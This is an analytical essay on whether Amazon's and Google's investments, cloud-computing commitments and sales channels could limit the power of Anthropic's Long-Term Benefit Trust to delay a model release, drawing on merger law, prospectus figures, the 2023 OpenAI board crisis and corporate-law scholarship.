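After these changes, the CMA would probably have to decide whether Amazon has material influence over Anthropic. It left that question open before because the deal met neither the turnover test nor the share of supply test. The CMA closed Google's case because it did not find material influence, so higher turnover alone would not change that result. It would need evidence that Google's larger investment, or the computing contracts that came with it, had given Google influence it lacked in 2024.

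The CMA normally has four months to order an in-depth investigation of a completed deal, counted from completion or from when the important facts become known, whichever is later. If the CMA concluded that Google's purchase of 20 November 2026 had given Google material influence over Anthropic, it would have until about 20 March 2027 to order one.

No authority in the US, UK, EU or Germany appears to have announced a competition review of the 2026 investments or the listing. The FTC is investigating Anthropic, but over potential consumer harms. Ruberry (2026) reported the start of that inquiry, which also covers OpenAI, in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. By late October, the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

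EU merger rules require "decisive influence", a higher standard than the UK's, so a minority stake without votes or vetoes would rarely qualify. German law also covers purchases that bring an investor to 25% of a company's capital, even without votes, and smaller stakes that give the investor "competitively significant influence". If all Amazon's remaining notes converted, it would hold 23.6%, just below the 25% threshold.

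Lichtenberg reports that Khan told Axios in November 2026 that the two stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Khan had left the FTC by then, so this was a former official's opinion. Anthropic similarly warned in its prospectus that the conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

### Merger control and the trust's independence

When Anthropic releases a model is part of its policy in the marketplace. An investor that could make the board release a model before the board judged it safe would probably have material influence. The CMA's finding is therefore some evidence that Google lacked that power in 2024. The trust's board majority cannot explain the finding, because the trust did not gain the right to elect a majority until 2026.

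A finding that Google had material influence over Anthropic would not prove that the trust had failed, either. Google could have such influence over the prices Anthropic charges cloud customers, for example, while the directors remained free to stop a dangerous release. UK merger law also does not test whether the trustees would replace directors who neglected safety, or whether they would stand up to the founders.

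## Whether dependence on Amazon and Google weakens the trust

Amazon and Google cannot outvote the trust, but Anthropic buys computing power from both, sells through both and may still receive money from both. A critic of the trust could therefore argue that the two companies do not need votes:

1. The trust can act on Anthropic only through the directors it elects.
2. Those directors run a company that needs Amazon and Google.
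3. A supplier can impose costs on a customer without having a vote.
4. Directors may therefore avoid decisions that Amazon and Google would dislike, even when the trustees would support those decisions.

Dependence on Amazon and Google can influence Anthropic's directors without either company making a threat. Directors can guess how a supplier would react to a delayed model and drop the delay before anyone outside the boardroom hears of it, which makes the influence hard to detect.

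### What the trustees can do themselves

The trustees can appoint and remove most of Anthropic's directors, but they cannot sign a contract, stop a training run or withhold a model. A decision to release a dangerous model might not even reach the board. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for deferring to the board on such decisions. OpenAI has a more specific arrangement. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

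Four determined directors could stop a release despite the missing mandate, because a Delaware board has general authority over the company's business and can replace the chief executive. But the trust has to find four such people, and it has to learn about a decision early enough to replace any who give in to pressure.

### Computing power, sales and money

Anthropic's largest obligations to Amazon and Google are for computing power. It has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. The prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, makes these sums due "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Google may also supply another $125 billion to $150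 billion of computing between 2028 and 2031, which is not counted in the minimum.

Anthropic has signed computing deals with Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda as well as with Amazon and Google. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its total commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The Amazon and Google minimums make up roughly a quarter of that.

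These sums measure what Anthropic owes, not how easily it could replace a supplier. The third quarter of 2026 gives some evidence about that. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, at prices it called significantly higher than those in its multi-year deals. That cost, together with $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations, helped turn a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss. Anthropic could evidently find a lot of computing at short notice, though some of it may have come from Amazon or Google.

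Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies for sales grew quickly and may now be easing. In 2023, only 11% of its revenue came from customers who bought Claude through an Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account. Such customers provided about 44% from January to September 2026, as Lichtenberg reports from the prospectus. EconoTimes put the share at 48% for the first half of 2026, so the third-quarter share must have been about 40% to bring the nine-month figure down to 44%. All these figures include Microsoft, so Amazon and Google account for less. On these sales, the cloud company keeps a fee and can see Anthropic's prices and terms on its platform.

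If Amazon stopped offering Claude, Anthropic would not necessarily lose the customers who buy it there, because they could buy directly from Anthropic. But they would have to sign a new contract and do some technical work to switch, and Amazon could offer them its own Nova models in the meantime.

The money Amazon and Google have yet to invest is now their weakest source of leverage over Anthropic. Google can tie its remaining $10 billion to revenue targets. Amazon's remaining investment, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) put at $15.0 billion in July, depends on milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised about $117 billion more. Together, these sums are about ten times what Amazon and Google might still invest.

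### How a supplier could impose costs

Anthropic acknowledged the conflict in its prospectus, warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It added that they might put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, including rivals of Anthropic that they have invested in. Amazon, for example, has invested in OpenAI. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that anyone has exploited the conflict, though it is good evidence that the conflict exists.

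A cloud company that refused outright to deliver capacity would probably breach its contract. It could more safely deliver late, give the newest chips to another customer, decline to expand a contract or steer undecided customers towards its own models. Each of these has an innocent commercial explanation, so Anthropic's directors might never know whether any of them was meant as punishment.

Such tactics would also cost Amazon and Google money. They earn the contracted money only as they deliver the capacity, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment is about 19% of AWS's backlog of signed future business. Both companies are also shareholders, so a weaker Anthropic would reduce the value of their stakes. If only one of them had a grievance, Anthropic could give more of its future business to the other. That protection is weaker when the board does something both dislike, such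 as holding back a profitable model.

Suppliers' contracts also give them rights over financing and unpaid rent that their shares do not. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### If the board delayed a model

Suppose the trust's four directors decide, against the other three, to hold back Anthropic's next model for six months and slow the training of its successor. They may soon have reason to consider this, because in November 2026 Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet the definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for deciding what precautions its models need.

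The table spreads each minimum evenly over its contract and compares the result with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $67.8 billion a year. The averages are illustrative because actual payments may be uneven.

| Supplier | Minimum commitment | Average per year (illustration) | Share of annualised revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | $16.5 billion | 24% |
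| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $11.0 billion | 16% |
| **Together** | **$231.3 billion** | **$27.5 billion** | **41%** |

Anthropic would still owe all of this during the delay, or about $14 billion over six months. It could use the capacity for existing customers or safety research, but it would have a lot to reassign. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

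The effect on revenue is harder to predict. Existing models would stay on sale, but many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and some would probably switch to a rival's newer model. If revenue fell by a fifth, the two minimums would take up about 51% of it instead of 41%. Amazon and Google would also collect less in fees from their marketplaces.

Anthropic might lose Google's last $10 billion if it missed the revenue targets. Amazon's money would be at risk if Anthropic trained more slowly and so took less of Amazon's capacity, but perhaps not if Anthropic took the capacity on schedule and used it for something else. The delay would put at most about $25 billion of funding at risk, and Anthropic could now do without that money.

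Payments to all suppliers matter more. Anthropic must pay them about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The September cash and the money from the listing would cover those payments more than three times over, before any other costs. Anthropic could therefore withstand a delay of six months, but it might not withstand one of several years, because the payments would continue while rivals released better models.

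Amazon and Google could raise objections with management, and public stockholders could sell their shares. The three directors outside the trust's control could argue against the delay, but they would lose the vote. The founders could do more than any of these groups, because they and the employees may be able to override the trust.

### Pressure to grow without an investor's help

The computing contracts push Anthropic to grow even if Amazon and Google never comment on a safety decision. Explaining in the S-1 how it would meet its commitments, Anthropic wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It also expected its growth rate to decline. To make its income more predictable, it offers discounts to business customers who agree to minimum spending over several years. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urged investors to test whether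 the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

Changing suppliers would not remove this pressure. A company that builds data centres for Anthropic will usually want a long commitment in return, whether or not it owns Anthropic's shares. About three-quarters of Anthropic's commitments are already to companies other than Amazon and Google.

Competition pushes in the same direction. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter cite a change Anthropic made to its safety policy in February 2026. Anthropic had previously paused work on models it might classify as dangerous, but said it would stop doing so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier AI on its own. Pressure from Amazon or Google is not needed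 to explain either position.

The board has the most control over this pressure before Anthropic signs a contract. Anthropic signed its Amazon contract in April 2026 and cannot cancel it unless Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic amended its Google contract through October, and for much of that time the trust was one director short of its majority. Directors who wanted to keep the option of slowing down could have asked for shorter terms or smaller minimums, but the third quarter suggests how much more Anthropic would have paid.

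### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board had more formal power in 2023 than Anthropic's trust has now. Its directors chose their own successors, and investors could not override them. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat. It learned only minutes beforehand that the board was dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman.

Fried and Reiter describe how OpenAI's board failed to keep Altman out. Microsoft publicly affirmed its partnership with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return, and other investors also campaigned to bring him back. The board refused and appointed a new interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's former board chair, would lead a new research team at Microsoft. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board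 resigned and Altman returned. Altman soon returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

OpenAI's directors were willing to lose the company. When its strategy chief argued that they could not have a duty to let it die, one director replied that its destruction could be consistent with their mission. Yet even with that determination and full legal control, the board could not keep its decision from being reversed.

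In this account, Microsoft's most effective move was to offer OpenAI's employees jobs, rather than to threaten OpenAI's supply of computing power. Amazon and Google both develop AI models, so either could make the same offer to Anthropic's employees if the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei. Employees would have much less reason to leave together if the directors only delayed a model. The OpenAI case also may not show what would happen after a safety decision. An independent review attributed Sam Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, as Stokel-Walker notes, although Fried and Reiter think that worries about hasty commercialisation played a part.

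### The dispute with the Department of War

In early 2026, the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted military contractors' use of Claude. According to AllMind, a court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

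The dispute put Amazon and Google in an awkward position, because both sell cloud services to the military. In March, Reuters reported that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that some investors were trying to calm the conflict. But there is no public evidence that Amazon or Google told Anthropic to drop its limits, or threatened to withhold computing power or money.

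The companies' public actions helped Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to the department, and Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. In April, Amazon and Google paid Anthropic a combined $15 billion more.

Anthropic thus defied a powerful customer on a matter of principle without losing its two largest suppliers. But Amazon and Google lost relatively little from the refusal, since they could still sell Claude to almost everyone else. Delaying a new model would affect far more of their customers. The dispute is also weak evidence about the trust, because its fourth director had not yet joined the board and Anthropic's management led the refusal.

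### Scholars' doubts and the founders' votes

Corporate-law scholars disagree about how arrangements like the trust are likely to fail. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School wrote about OpenAI in 2023 that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much cash. Gad Weiss argued in 2025 that investors who pay in stages can use that leverage to make a company give safety a lower priority, and that technology companies with influence over an AI start-up can advance their own interests in the same way. Fried and Reiter, who cite both scholars, call this the standard critique, which holds that people appointed to guard a mission will do too little to protect it.

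Google's revenue targets closely match what Weiss described, but they would have mattered more before Anthropic raised money from the public. Tallarita's argument remains more relevant because Anthropic still needs enormous sums for computing, even if more of the money now comes from customers and public stockholders.

Fried and Reiter are more worried that such guardians will do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021, the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, then gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. The directors had harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. (Fried served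 as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper discusses.) Fried and Reiter think the power to override Anthropic's trust reduces this risk, but they accept that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

Morley and colleagues, who designed the trust, called it an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they have no personal reason to please Amazon or Google. But even a disinterested trustee must care whether Anthropic can pay for computing, because the company cannot pursue its mission if it runs out of money.

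Since the listing, the founders probably limit the trust more than Amazon and Google do. They have votes, and they also lead Anthropic, which negotiates the computing contracts, so they have a large say in how much the company depends on its suppliers.

The founders' votes can also protect the trust. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes would help shield the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. If the founders supported the trust's directors in delaying a model, investors who objected could not outvote the founders. But if the founders opposed the delay, Amazon and Google would have allies with the formal power they lack.
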